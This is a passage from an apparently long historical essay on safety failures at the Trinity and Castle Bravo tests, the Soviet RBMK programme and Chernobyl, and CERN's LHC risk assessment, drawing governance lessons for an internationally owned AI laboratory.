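Nolan's plan had set a limit of 5 roentgens for a single exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer approved evacuating people only if their total exposure reached 60 to 100 roentgens. Sixty roentgens was equal to 600 days at the official limit, and the figure did not include exposure from inhaled or swallowed dust. An Army detachment of 144 men waited near the site with vehicles, tents and enough supplies to keep 450 people for two days. Officials had written one press release about an exploding ammunition dump and another blaming gas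 shells in case they had to evacuate people.

The test took place on 16 July, and the detachment stood down at about one o'clock that afternoon. Monitors briefly feared they would have to evacuate people, but judged the readings too low to justify it. A few days later, Warren wrote to Groves that the dust had been a potentially "very serious hazard" over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He privately told Nolan that monitors had found 30 to 40 roentgens near many houses and 230 in one canyon, and that a steady wind would have caused "a high mortality". Louis Hempelmann, who ran the Los Alamos medical group, later said "We were terribly lucky". The cloud had risen far higher than expected, which helped to disperse the material.

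The planners had overlooked some of the people most at risk. The Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near the contaminated canyon, did not appear in any survey made before the test. Mr Ratliff recalled that for several days the ground looked as if it were covered with light snow. Hempelmann calculated that the family received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the two-week limit was 1.4. Even if the planners had known about them, the dose was too low to trigger an evacuation. Nobody monitored a girls' camp at Ruidoso that also received significant fallout.

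Staff from Los Alamos visited the Ratliffs repeatedly, examined them and sampled their drinking water, but apparently never mentioned a possible risk to their health. Hempelmann later said that a few people had probably received too much radiation but neither side could prove it: "So we just assumed we got away with it." Researchers at the US National Cancer Institute have since estimated that the fallout accounts for 9.7 per cent of thyroid cancers and 0.3 per cent of all cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945. Congress left these residents out of a compensation law in 1990 and did not add them until 2025.

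This helps explain why leaders who carefully checked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere were careless about the people living near the test site. The ignition calculation took few resources and revealed no secrets. Moving families off their ranches before dawn, or waiting for a better wind, would have made the project less secret or delayed it.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but it produced 15 megatons.

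The designers misjudged the bomb's fuel, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter of the two natural forms of lithium, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium in the bomb was lithium-6. Most of the rest was lithium-7, which the designers expected to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and this reaction releases another neutron. The bomb produced many fast neutrons, so it made much more tritium than the designers had calculated. The extra fusion released more fast neutrons, which split uranium in the bomb's casing, and the fission of that uranium created most of the fallout.

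LA-602 had assumed the largest plausible rate for a nuclear reaction that nobody had measured, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo used a low estimate for lithium-7. Their estimate was a reasonable best guess for designing a weapon, but a poor basis for deciding how far away people needed to be.

The wind was a separate problem. On the night before the test, forecasts showed that winds at some altitudes were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll roughly 100 miles to the east. The leaders of the task force confirmed the shot at a midnight briefing. Their scientific head was Alvin Graves, who had been standing behind Slotin during the 1946 accident. The task force did not evacuate the people of Rongelap, although the Navy had done so in 1946 before two far smaller tests at Bikini.

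White powder began falling on Rongelap within hours, and children played in it. That afternoon, the radiation meter at an American weather station on another atoll, Rongerik, went off its scale. The task force evacuated the servicemen there the next day and the 64 people on Rongelap the day after that. By then the Rongelap people had received about 175 roentgens each. Many had been vomiting, and burns and hair loss followed.

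The powder also fell on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat about 80 miles from Bikini and outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. His Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, announced on 11 March that a "routine atomic test" had unexpectedly exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to some radioactivity. It added that there were no burns and everyone was well. At the end of the month its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said the *Lucky Dragon* must have been well inside the danger zone. The Commission would not tell the crew's doctors what the fallout contained, because the mixture could have revealed how the bomb worked. It published its first general account of the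 fallout nearly a year after the test. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million without accepting liability.

The task force greatly enlarged the danger zone and, less than four weeks after Castle Bravo, fired another lithium-fuelled bomb, which produced 11 megatons instead of the 4 originally predicted.

The islanders nominally had international protection, because the United States governed the Marshall Islands as a United Nations trust territory and had agreed to protect the inhabitants' health. In April 1954 Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN to end the tests or, failing that, to require better precautions. The UN's Trusteeship Council urged precautions but did not ask for an end to the tests, which it had no power to impose. The overseers of an internationally owned AI laboratory would be in much the same position if they could only make recommendations.

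The people of Rongelap returned home in 1957 and left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. In 2010, researchers at the National Cancer Institute reconstructed the doses and estimated that fallout would cause about 55 per cent (uncertainty range 28 to 69 per cent) of all cancers among the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae. For the whole population of the Marshall Islands, they estimated 1.6 per cent.

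### How far the war excuses the programme

Hutchinson and colleagues, who work at Los Alamos, ask readers not to dismiss the early criticality experiments as sloppy. They point out that in 1945 thousands of troops were dying every day and nobody could yet calculate accurately when a complicated assembly would become critical. This is a fair defence of the accidents in February and June. It is weaker for Daghlian's, because Japan had announced its surrender and anyone could foresee dropping a brick without knowing nuclear physics. It does not apply to Slotin, who gave his demonstration in peacetime, after a colleague had died in nearly the same way.

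The war explains the hurry and secrecy before the Trinity test. Ignorance is also a partial excuse, because doctors knew little about the long-term effects of low doses or of plutonium in the body. But the project exceeded the exposure limit of the time, and its own scientists had predicted the fallout. Wartime secrecy also cannot explain why the staff who visited the Ratliffs that autumn still told them nothing, because the bomb was no longer secret after the United States dropped one on Hiroshima on 6 August.

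By 1954 the United States was at peace but in an arms race with the Soviet Union, which had tested a bomb containing lithium fuel the previous August. The lithium-7 error was a real gap in knowledge, but it does not account for most of the harm. If fallout were proportional to yield, a 6-megaton explosion in the same wind would still have given the people of Rongelap about 70 roentgens, more than the Ratliffs received. This is a rough estimate, because a smaller cloud would have spread differently. But the programme had known about the hazard since Trinity, when Warren, with a bomb about 700 times weaker than Castle Bravo in mind, recommended that future tests take place at least 150 miles from any population.

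## The Soviet reactor programme and the Chernobyl accident

The Soviet Union also built its first atomic bombs in secret and in a hurry. The ministry in charge of the bombs later designed many of the country's nuclear power stations, and on 26 April 1986 one of its reactors exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. As at Los Alamos and Bikini, people inside the programme had seen the danger. In the Soviet case they had also worked out how to remove it, and they had more than two years to do so before the accident.

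### A weapons ministry that designed power stations

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which developed Soviet nuclear weapons, had its own closed cities and employed many of the country's leading scientists. Nikolai Steinberg, an engineer who led a later Soviet inquiry into Chernobyl, told Nuclear Engineering International that the ministry's achievements were unique, but that its freedom from outside oversight, criticism and competition had made it arrogant.

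One of the ministry's plants, Mayak in the southern Urals, made plutonium for bombs and kept the liquid radioactive waste in underground tanks that needed constant cooling. The cooling failed in one tank, the waste dried out and heated up, and on 29 September 1957 it exploded. The explosion was chemical, not nuclear, but it spread radioactive material over a strip of land about 300 kilometres long. The authorities moved roughly 10,000 people away over the next two years and told them little about why.

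The Soviet government did not admit to the Mayak explosion until 1989, although Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, had described it in the West in 1976. By 1992 officials could discuss it freely. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) quotes an American embassy cable from January 1992 in which a Soviet physicist used the explosion to estimate how long the land around Chernobyl would stay unsafe. The concealment kept almost everyone outside the ministry from learning anything from the explosion for three decades, though it did not cause the Chernobyl accident. The ministry later handled a reactor accident with much the same secrecy.

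In September 1966 the government approved a plan for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977. A new reactor, the RBMK, was to supply 8 gigawatts of it. The weapons ministry would be responsible for its design, and the Ministry of Power would run the stations. Two institutes under the weapons ministry divided the scientific work. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow was the scientific manager, and a design institute called NIKIET, under Nikolai Dollezhal, was the chief designer.

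Planners considered three types of reactor for Chernobyl. They rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds, but its design was further advanced and its equipment easier to obtain. Two ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969. This history comes from the report of Steinberg's commission, annexed to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). Steinberg attributed the choice to the state's need for money. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power at home so that it could export more oil and gas, but its factories could not mass-produce the heavy steel vessels that the main alternative required.

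The pressure to produce electricity also affected the reactor's safety systems. Normally an emergency system stops a reactor as fast as possible. The RBMK's designers called this unacceptable for a plant that supplied a large share of its grid, and planned a complete shutdown only if the plant lost all power. In other emergencies, the system would reduce the reactor's output in a controlled way. Steinberg's commission concluded that the designers had judged an emergency system by how well it served the electricity supply.

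According to the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who headed the government inquiry into the accident, told the Soviet leadership that all attention at Chernobyl had gone to producing power. Soviet nuclear plants had 1,042 emergency shutdowns in the previous five-year period, 104 of them at Chernobyl. The Ministry of Power's governing board had not discussed nuclear safety since 1983. There was still no training centre for RBMK reactor staff, although the government had ordered one in 1980.

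The Soviet Union had strict safety rules on paper. Designers had to list every departure from them and get the regulator's permission. They listed none for the part of the Chernobyl plant that included Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded, and three supervisory bodies approved the safety report in 1975. Steinberg's commission later found that the design broke nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety rules. In 1975, the body that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry. It became a separate committee only about three years before the accident, and even then it belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. INSAG concluded that it had not functioned as an independent part of the safety system.

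### The positive void coefficient

An RBMK is a stack of graphite blocks 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. Nearly 1,700 vertical tubes containing uranium fuel and water run through it. The fuel heats the water until it boils, and the steam drives turbines. The heat comes from a chain reaction, in which splitting uranium nuclei release neutrons that split other nuclei. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, while the water absorbs some of them.

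Steam is much less dense than water and absorbs far fewer neutrons, so boiling leaves more of them to carry on the chain reaction. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient describes how the chain reaction changes as the proportion of steam rises. If the coefficient is positive, more steam increases the power, which boils more water. Most Western reactors rely on water to slow the neutrons as well as to cool the fuel, so losing the water stops the chain reaction.

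Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. At zero, power is constant, and above zero it rises. Physicists often express reactivity in multiples of β, the fraction of neutrons (under 1 per cent) that emerge after a delay. Between zero and 1β, the rise in power depends on these delayed neutrons, which leaves time to control it. Above 1β, the immediate neutrons alone are enough to keep the reaction growing, and power can multiply within a fraction of a second.

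INSAG-7 gives the effect on reactivity of losing all the cooling water as −2β in a core of fresh fuel, which would make the reactor safer. With the normal working mix of old and new fuel, the effect was +4β to +5β, several times the amount needed for a runaway. The void coefficient, which is the change in reactivity for each percentage point of steam, rose from −1.3 × 10⁻⁴ with fresh fuel to between +2.0 × 10⁻⁴ and +2.5 × 10⁻⁴ with the working mix.

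A new RBMK core contained more than 200 extra absorbers, fixed pieces that soaked up surplus neutrons. Operators removed them as the fuel aged, which got more energy from each load but made the void coefficient positive. At the first RBMK, in Leningrad, the measured coefficient rose from −0.22β with 211 of these absorbers to +5.1β with 32. Unit 4 at Chernobyl had one left at the time of the accident.

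What the designers had expected is not entirely clear. INSAG noted that their documents gave a negative coefficient, but Steinberg's commission found that they had foreseen a high positive one and accepted it for fuel economy. They had certainly underestimated it. In their analysis of a major pipe break, reactivity rose to +2β and then fell below zero as the last water disappeared, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations from 1980 onwards gave +5β and a runaway reaction. The designers had not calculated the coefficient for power below half of the maximum, where the reactor turned out to be most dangerous.

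### Control rods that could raise the power

Operators controlled the reactor with 211 rods containing boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons. Inserting the rods lowered the power. Most had a length of graphite hanging below the boron to keep water out of the space left by a withdrawn rod. This made each rod more effective, because inserting it replaced graphite, which absorbs very few neutrons, rather than water, which absorbs more.

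But the graphite was shorter than the core. When a rod was fully out, the graphite sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below. As the rod came down, the graphite displaced the water below it. Because that water had been absorbing neutrons, reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the boron had travelled far enough to reduce it. Engineers call this a "positive scram" (a scram is an emergency shutdown). The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in.

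The designers' first draft, from 1965, would have avoided the problem because both the absorber and the graphite ran the full 7 metres of the core. Later versions shortened both and reduced the number of emergency rods from 68 to 21, or to 24 in the later reactors.

One or two rods moving this way would do little harm, but it was dangerous to withdraw nearly all of them and then insert them together. The danger depended on the operating reactivity margin, roughly the number of rods' worth of absorption still in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that with a margin of 30 rods, an emergency shutdown strongly suppressed the reaction from the start. With 15, the rods removed less than 1β of reactivity in the first six seconds. With 7, they added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

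The rules required operators to shut down if the margin fell to 15 rods, but presented the margin as a way to keep power even across a very large core. Nobody had told the operators that the emergency system depended on it. The control desk had no gauge for the margin, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it.

Four years after the accident, a specialist from the scientific manager's side admitted that relying on instructions had been a mistake. He said that many accident-free years with military reactors had persuaded people that correct instructions were enough, although reactor accidents on Soviet submarines had already killed sailors.

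### Warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975 an accident at Leningrad's first RBMK destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. Steinberg's commission found this unconvincing because the experts the weapons ministry appointed in 1976 had recommended changes to the reactor itself. The experts wanted a faster emergency system to counter the void effect and more calculations of what would happen when water turned to steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, a deputy chief engineer at Chernobyl, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995 that they had also called for a lower void coefficient and redesigned control rods.

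Soviet engineers began making these same repairs to every RBMK after Chernobyl. The Leningrad reactor had also been running with a margin well below 15 rods, as Chernobyl's Unit 4 would be in 1986. But the people who ran the other RBMK plants never learned the real causes. In 1980 NIKIET produced its own list of the reactor's dangerous characteristics, including that the void coefficient worsened as the margin fell. In 1982 fuel and a channel failed in Chernobyl's Unit 1. The Ministry of Power removed the chief engineer but, according to Shcherbina, never established the cause.

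Physicists discovered the positive scram effect in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Soviet Lithuania and the other Unit 4 at Chernobyl, which later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute wrote that December that the effect was extremely dangerous and that closer study would probably reveal more situations in which it mattered. Proposals at the time were to redesign the control rods, analyse emergencies using the rods' measured behaviour, and meanwhile limit how many could be fully withdrawn.

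The chief designer told the other organisations and all the RBMK plants about the problem in February 1984. He said he would change the design and restrict the number of fully withdrawn rods to 150, with the others at least half a metre into the core. INSAG found that he did not change the design and that the plants never adopted the restriction. The restriction would not have been enough anyway, since Steinberg's commission calculated that it would still have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods. NIKIET had proposed a better remedy in 1977, pushing shorter rods up from the bottom of the core during an emergency shutdown, but most units, including Unit 4, did not have it in 1986.

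INSAG thought people had stopped pursuing the matter because they believed the conditions for a positive scram would never arise. Cost may have mattered too. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the safety measures would make the reactors less economical. Lack of a solution did not cause the delay, since Soviet officials announced the main technical repairs less than six weeks after the explosion.

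### The night of 25 to 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a safety test. If the plant lost its outside electricity, its cooling pumps would need power until the diesel generators started. The designers planned to draw that power from a turbine still spinning after its steam had been cut off. Unit 4 had gone into service in December 1983 without a successful test of this arrangement, and earlier attempts at the plant had not fully worked.

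Shcherbina said the plant should have cleared the test with the designers and the regulator, but Steinberg's commission found that the rules did not require this. Either way, nobody outside the plant reviewed a test that involved switching off part of the safety equipment.

Operators began reducing power just after one in the morning on 25 April, with a margin of 31 rods. By 07:10 the margin had fallen to 13.2 rods, and they should have shut the reactor down. They kept it running. However, according to a note in the log, the computer was leaving 12 rods out of its calculation. At 14:00 they disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The electricity controller in Kiev then asked them to postpone the test because the grid needed power. Unit 4 ran at half power for another nine hours with its emergency cooling still disconnected.

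The operators resumed reducing power at 23:10, and a new shift took over at midnight. The plan called for a test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, between a fifth and a third of full power. At 00:28, while an operator was switching between control systems, the power fell from about 500 megawatts to 30, and investigators never found the cause.

By then xenon, a by-product of fission that strongly absorbs neutrons, was building up in the core, as it does for hours after a reactor's power drops. The operators withdrew more rods to overcome it. By about 01:00 they had raised the power to 200 megawatts, and Dyatlov, who was in charge of the test, decided to hold it there. INSAG believed they could not raise it any further, but Dyatlov insisted that they could have and that 200 megawatts was enough for the test.

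The operators then started the last two of the eight main pumps, again following the plan. The extra flow left very little steam in the core, so a rise in power could turn a great deal of water into steam. At 01:22:30 the margin was equivalent to about 8 rods. Nobody in the control room knew this figure, which specialists calculated from tapes after the accident.

At 01:23:04 the operators shut off steam to the turbine and the test began. As the turbine slowed, four of the pumps slowed too, and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 35 seconds. The automatic controls compensated, and the power did not rise. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, AZ-5.

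All the rods began moving down together. Three seconds later, alarms showed that power was high and climbing fast. Power probably reached 140 to 400 times the reactor's full level, according to the nuclear safety writer David Mosey in Nuclear Engineering International. The fuel broke apart and turned the surrounding water to steam. The chamber around the core could withstand only two fuel tubes bursting at once. When more burst, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tore the remaining tubes and jammed the rods about halfway in. The reactor had no containment building to hold what escaped.

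Thirty-one people died in the explosion or soon afterwards, most of them from radiation sickness, and the authorities evacuated about 135,000. Estimates of later deaths vary widely. A United Nations study in 2005 projected about 4,000 among clean-up workers and evacuees, while Greenpeace attributed 200,000 deaths to the accident between 1990 and 2004.

### What the Soviet delegation told Vienna

V. P. Volkov led research on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute. On 1 May, within a week of the explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the cause was the reactor's design, specifically its control rods and void coefficient, and not the staff. He then wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of a government scientific council, which blamed the accident entirely on the staff. Aleksandrov's institute was the reactor's scientific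 manager, so he was chairing a review of its work.

On 3 July Shcherbina gave the Politburo a franker account. He ranked the operators' mistakes first, but called RBMKs potentially dangerous and described both the void effect and the fault in the rods. Savranskaya rightly concludes that the leadership knew by then that the design was at fault. Steinberg goes further and remembers the Politburo as stressing the designers' errors, but Shcherbina did not rank the causes that way.

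Seven weeks later a Soviet delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov presented its report at an IAEA meeting in Vienna. The report attributed the accident to an "extremely improbable combination" of rule-breaking by the staff. The delegation was open about the void effect but did not mention the positive scram.

INSAG published its first report, INSAG-1, that September and largely adopted this account. Its members had reason to find it plausible, because the Soviet report was long and unusually candid for its time, and the operators really had broken some rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* quoted an anonymous IAEA safety analyst who was already calling the accident human error just before the meeting. INSAG warned that its report would probably contain mistakes. But in 1992 it admitted that it had not tried to develop other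 explanations, and that it had lacked the evidence to check whether the rules the operators supposedly broke were suitable.

The Soviet report blamed the accident on disobedient operators, but it also promised longer control rods and a better automatic shutdown system for the other RBMKs, a sign that the design was partly at fault. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge in power in their calculations, so they looked for another mechanism and proposed the positive scram. Soviet experts acknowledged it at a conference in Vienna in 1987.

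The Kurchatov Institute had examined 13 possible causes of the explosion in 1986 and found that only the effect of the rods fitted the recorded data. Steinberg still does not understand why the people who first knew the facts presented a different version abroad. He suspects that the weapons ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

### What INSAG changed in 1992

INSAG revised its judgement after reading two new Soviet reports, one by Steinberg's commission. Several of the operators' supposed violations turned out to have been permitted, or even required.

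| What happened | INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|---|
| The reactor ran below 700 megawatts | Procedures forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Operators disconnected the emergency cooling | They broke the rules | The chief engineer could authorise it. It did not affect the accident, but leaving it off for so long showed a poor safety culture |
| Operators blocked the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | That shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier |
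| Power fell to 30 megawatts | The operator made an error | The cause is unknown and may have been faulty equipment |
| The reactivity margin fell below the limit | Operators broke the rules | They did, and this was more dangerous than INSAG had realised, but they probably did not know the margin during the test |

INSAG now put more weight on the reactor's design, the regulator and the failure to act on lessons from Leningrad and Ignalina. The group called it "reprehensible" that the fault in the control rods had been known for so long without being corrected. It said that safety culture had been deficient throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, including among designers and regulators.

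INSAG still considered critical actions by the operators "most ill judged". It objected above all that they had changed the test on the spot when the reactor was not in the state they had planned for. They should have stopped to think, whether or not they knew about the rods, because a reactor that had just unexpectedly lost nearly all its power was a poor subject for an experiment. INSAG also declined to say for certain what had started the power surge, though it thought the rods had probably been decisive.

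### Dyatlov's objection

Dyatlov survived a radiation dose of about 600 rem. He went to prison in December 1986 and was released in 1990 on health grounds. He rejected both INSAG reports. He thought that the second repeated the accusations in the first, and that INSAG had taken advice from some of the same Soviet officials who had ignored the warnings.

Dyatlov's central point was that pressing the shutdown button caused the explosion. INSAG wrote as if the shutdown had worsened a surge that was already under way, but Dyatlov said that the operators pressed the button calmly, because the work was finished. Cancelling the experiment at the last moment would have changed nothing, since they would have shut the reactor down in the same way. The recorded data support him, because they show no rise in power before the operators pressed the button. Steinberg's commission also identified the pressing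 of the button as the initiating event, though it could not establish why the operator had pressed it.

Dyatlov also disputed the importance of the 700-megawatt level. He wrote that he had chosen it himself because a check of the safety valves needed plenty of steam, and that Soviet officials later turned it into a safety limit so that they could blame the staff. He believed that the reactor had come close to disaster before. After earlier emergency shutdowns, operators had sometimes seen brief alarms for excessive power and dismissed them as false, but he thought the rods had caused real surges. Volkov also complained that the Ministry of Power had paid too little attention to such signals.

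Dyatlov conceded one mistake by the staff, who had missed the fall in the margin from the permitted 15 rods to 8. He calculated that the seven-rod shortfall had added only 0.14 percentage points to a void effect that was already 2.5 to 3 per cent. His calculation omits the other effect of a low margin. With 15 rods, a shutdown would have reduced reactivity slowly, but with about 7 it increased reactivity for eight seconds. The operators' breach therefore mattered more than Dyatlov allowed, though only because of a fault in the rods that nobody had explained to them.

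Steinberg's commission offered him better support. It described a reactor running at full power, with a permitted margin of 26 rods, when an automatic system cut the power to 200 or 300 megawatts. Within about an hour, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 rods. Any attempt to shut down after that could have repeated the accident, even if the operators had done nothing wrong.

Most later accounts are closer to Dyatlov's view than to INSAG-1, although he had good reason to defend himself. Mosey attributes the operators' willingness to improvise and disable equipment to an industry that put electricity production first. Lederman's *Nuclear Safety Aspects* reported the conclusions of an international forum held ten years after the accident. The forum listed severe deficiencies in the reactor's design first, but still included violations of operating procedures and a poorly examined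 test plan.

### State ownership, secrecy and the Soviet system

Because the state owned the whole programme, the same government needed the electricity, wanted the export income, employed the designers and controlled the regulator. No part of the state stood to gain by insisting on an expensive repair. This conflict of interest is the failure most likely to recur in an internationally owned AI laboratory.

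Private owners, like states, can ignore safety warnings because they want to avoid trouble and expense. Mosey compares Chernobyl with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 188 people. Captains had told the company that ships were sailing with their doors open and had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but the directors did nothing.

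Secrecy did its clearest damage after the 1975 accident at Leningrad. If the ministry had told other plants what happened, their operators might have understood why a low reactivity margin was dangerous. After Ignalina, the chief designer did write to the plants about the control rods, but the warning failed because nobody had to act on it. By then, the ministry was mainly keeping a commercial power station's faults from the people who ran it, and its secrecy about reactors had little to do with foreign enemies.

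Other failures had more to do with the Soviet system. The country had no law on nuclear power, and no organisation was responsible for the overall safety of a plant. Legasov described how the Kurchatov Institute, the designers and various councils had come to share authority over the same reactor, so nobody in particular had to answer for the result. Critics also had few people to turn to. Dyatlov wrote that officials soon got rid of Volkov by giving him an invalidity pension. Even Dollezhal, the reactor's chief designer, could not speak freely. In *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986), the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev recalls a 1979 debate about building nuclear plants in densely populated areas and says that "they gagged" Dollezhal.

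These causes overlap, and one accident cannot show how much each contributed. A democratic government could own a reactor and still have a free press, a nuclear law and a regulator with real powers. But a secret programme in a democracy would lack some of those protections, as the Manhattan Project did when its Trinity test exposed people living downwind to fallout.

In 1986, INSAG's members were competent and came from many countries, but they depended on the Soviet government, which owned the reactor, for information. Their international membership did not help them find a fault that Soviet experts knew about but had not disclosed. The overseers of an AI laboratory would be equally dependent on its staff if they saw only the test results that the staff chose to present.

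The correction began at the Soviet nuclear regulator, which had recently gained stronger staff, many of whom had worked on the Chernobyl clean-up. When Steinberg's commission started work in 1990, the Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET still refused to give it the reactor's recorded data. The commission got the data from the Supreme Court, which had kept the evidence from the criminal investigation in a separate room because the papers were radioactive.

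## How CERN assessed whether its collider could destroy the Earth

In 2008 CERN, an intergovernmental organisation near Geneva with 20 member states, was preparing to start the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The collider sends two beams of protons in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them collide. Some people feared that the collisions might create an object that would destroy the Earth. CERN's physicists concluded that this could not happen and published their reasons, whereas Soviet officials had kept the faults of the Chernobyl reactor from the people who ran it. But most of the people who made CERN's assessment worked for CERN, and those who checked it advised CERN on its research.

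### The first fears and the 2003 study

The worry began with an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of the controversy, traces it to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American* in which Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but that it might conceivably produce strangelets.

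Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks, which are heavier. Nobody has ever seen a strangelet. If strangelets existed, were stable and had a negative charge, one might attract nuclei, turn them into more strange matter and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. Wilczek thought this implausible, but the press reported it. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report, and three theorists at CERN wrote a separate paper. Both groups judged RHIC safe.

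The Brookhaven report also dismissed the risk from black holes, on the grounds that a collider powerful enough to make them was unrealistic for the foreseeable future. Two years later, theorists including Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, pointed out that this might be wrong. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be far stronger than usual at tiny distances, and the LHC might make a black hole every second.

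CERN had by then appointed a panel of six scientists, one of them a CERN employee, to study the LHC. In 2003 the panel accepted that the collider would produce black holes if the new theory was right, but concluded that they would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in the 1970s that black holes give off radiation and shrink, and that the smallest shrink fastest. Most physicists believe him, but no experiment has been sensitive enough to detect the radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped establish the idea, wrote with a colleague that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit this radiation. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, the case for safety now depended on an effect that nobody had observed. In 2007 CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group to review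 the question again.

### The argument from cosmic rays

The group's report, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, relies mainly on the fact that similar collisions happen in nature. Cosmic rays are fast protons and nuclei that reach the Earth from space. When one of them hits a proton that is standing still, the energy available to create new particles is roughly

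collision energy = √(2 × E × m)

where E is the energy of the cosmic ray and m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 0.94 billion electron volts. For E = 10¹⁷ electron volts, this gives about 14 trillion electron volts (14 TeV), the same as two LHC protons colliding head-on at full power. The most energetic cosmic rays carry about a thousand times more energy than that.

Ellis and colleagues then estimated how many such collisions have already happened. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays of at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (4.5 billion years) gives more than 3 × 10²² hits. The LHC's two main detectors each expected about 10¹⁷ collisions over their lifetime, so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of roughly 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000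 times the surface area, has undergone about a billion, and all the stars in the visible universe about 10³¹. If such collisions often destroyed planets or stars, astronomers would see the results.

This directly rules out some of the feared outcomes. One was that a collision might tip empty space into a more stable state, creating a bubble that would expand and destroy everything in its path. Such a bubble would spread however fast it was moving when it formed, so if collisions could create one, cosmic rays would have done so long ago. Another fear was that collisions might create magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, which might break up protons. Their strong magnetic charge would stop them inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had created them at enormous speed, so the Earth's survival shows that any that exist are harmless.

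### Why slow black holes needed a further argument

Black holes are harder to rule out in this way. Two protons that meet head-on in the LHC have opposite momentum, so a heavy object they create may be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. But a cosmic ray strikes a target at rest, so the object it creates moves at nearly the speed of light. The Earth might have survived billions of years of cosmic rays only because every black hole they made passed straight through.

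*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) addressed this problem. Michelangelo Mangano was a CERN theorist and a member of the safety group. Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that Hawking was wrong and tiny black holes last for ever. Most would start with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. A charged object loses energy steadily as it moves through matter, so the Earth would stop charged black holes with a mass equivalent to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Both still exist, so charged black holes are not dangerous.

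A neutral black hole would affect matter only through gravity and would collide with roughly one particle on its way through the Earth, so neither the Earth nor the Sun could be relied on to stop it. Giddings and Mangano thought a stable black hole was unlikely to be neutral. The process that would remove its charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, and that process would have to work while Hawking radiation failed. They could not strictly exclude this, so they calculated how quickly a neutral black hole would grow inside the Earth. It would begin far smaller than an atomic nucleus and would rarely meet anything to absorb.

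The answer depends on how many dimensions there are. Four are familiar, three of space and one of time. These estimates assume that black holes grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest plausible rate in stars.

| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | What would happen to dense stars |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | Tens or hundreds of thousands of years | White dwarfs like the Sun in mass would survive only a few thousand years |
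| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | A black hole would consume a heavy white dwarf within about 80 million years |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | A black hole would consume a neutron star within about 10 million years |

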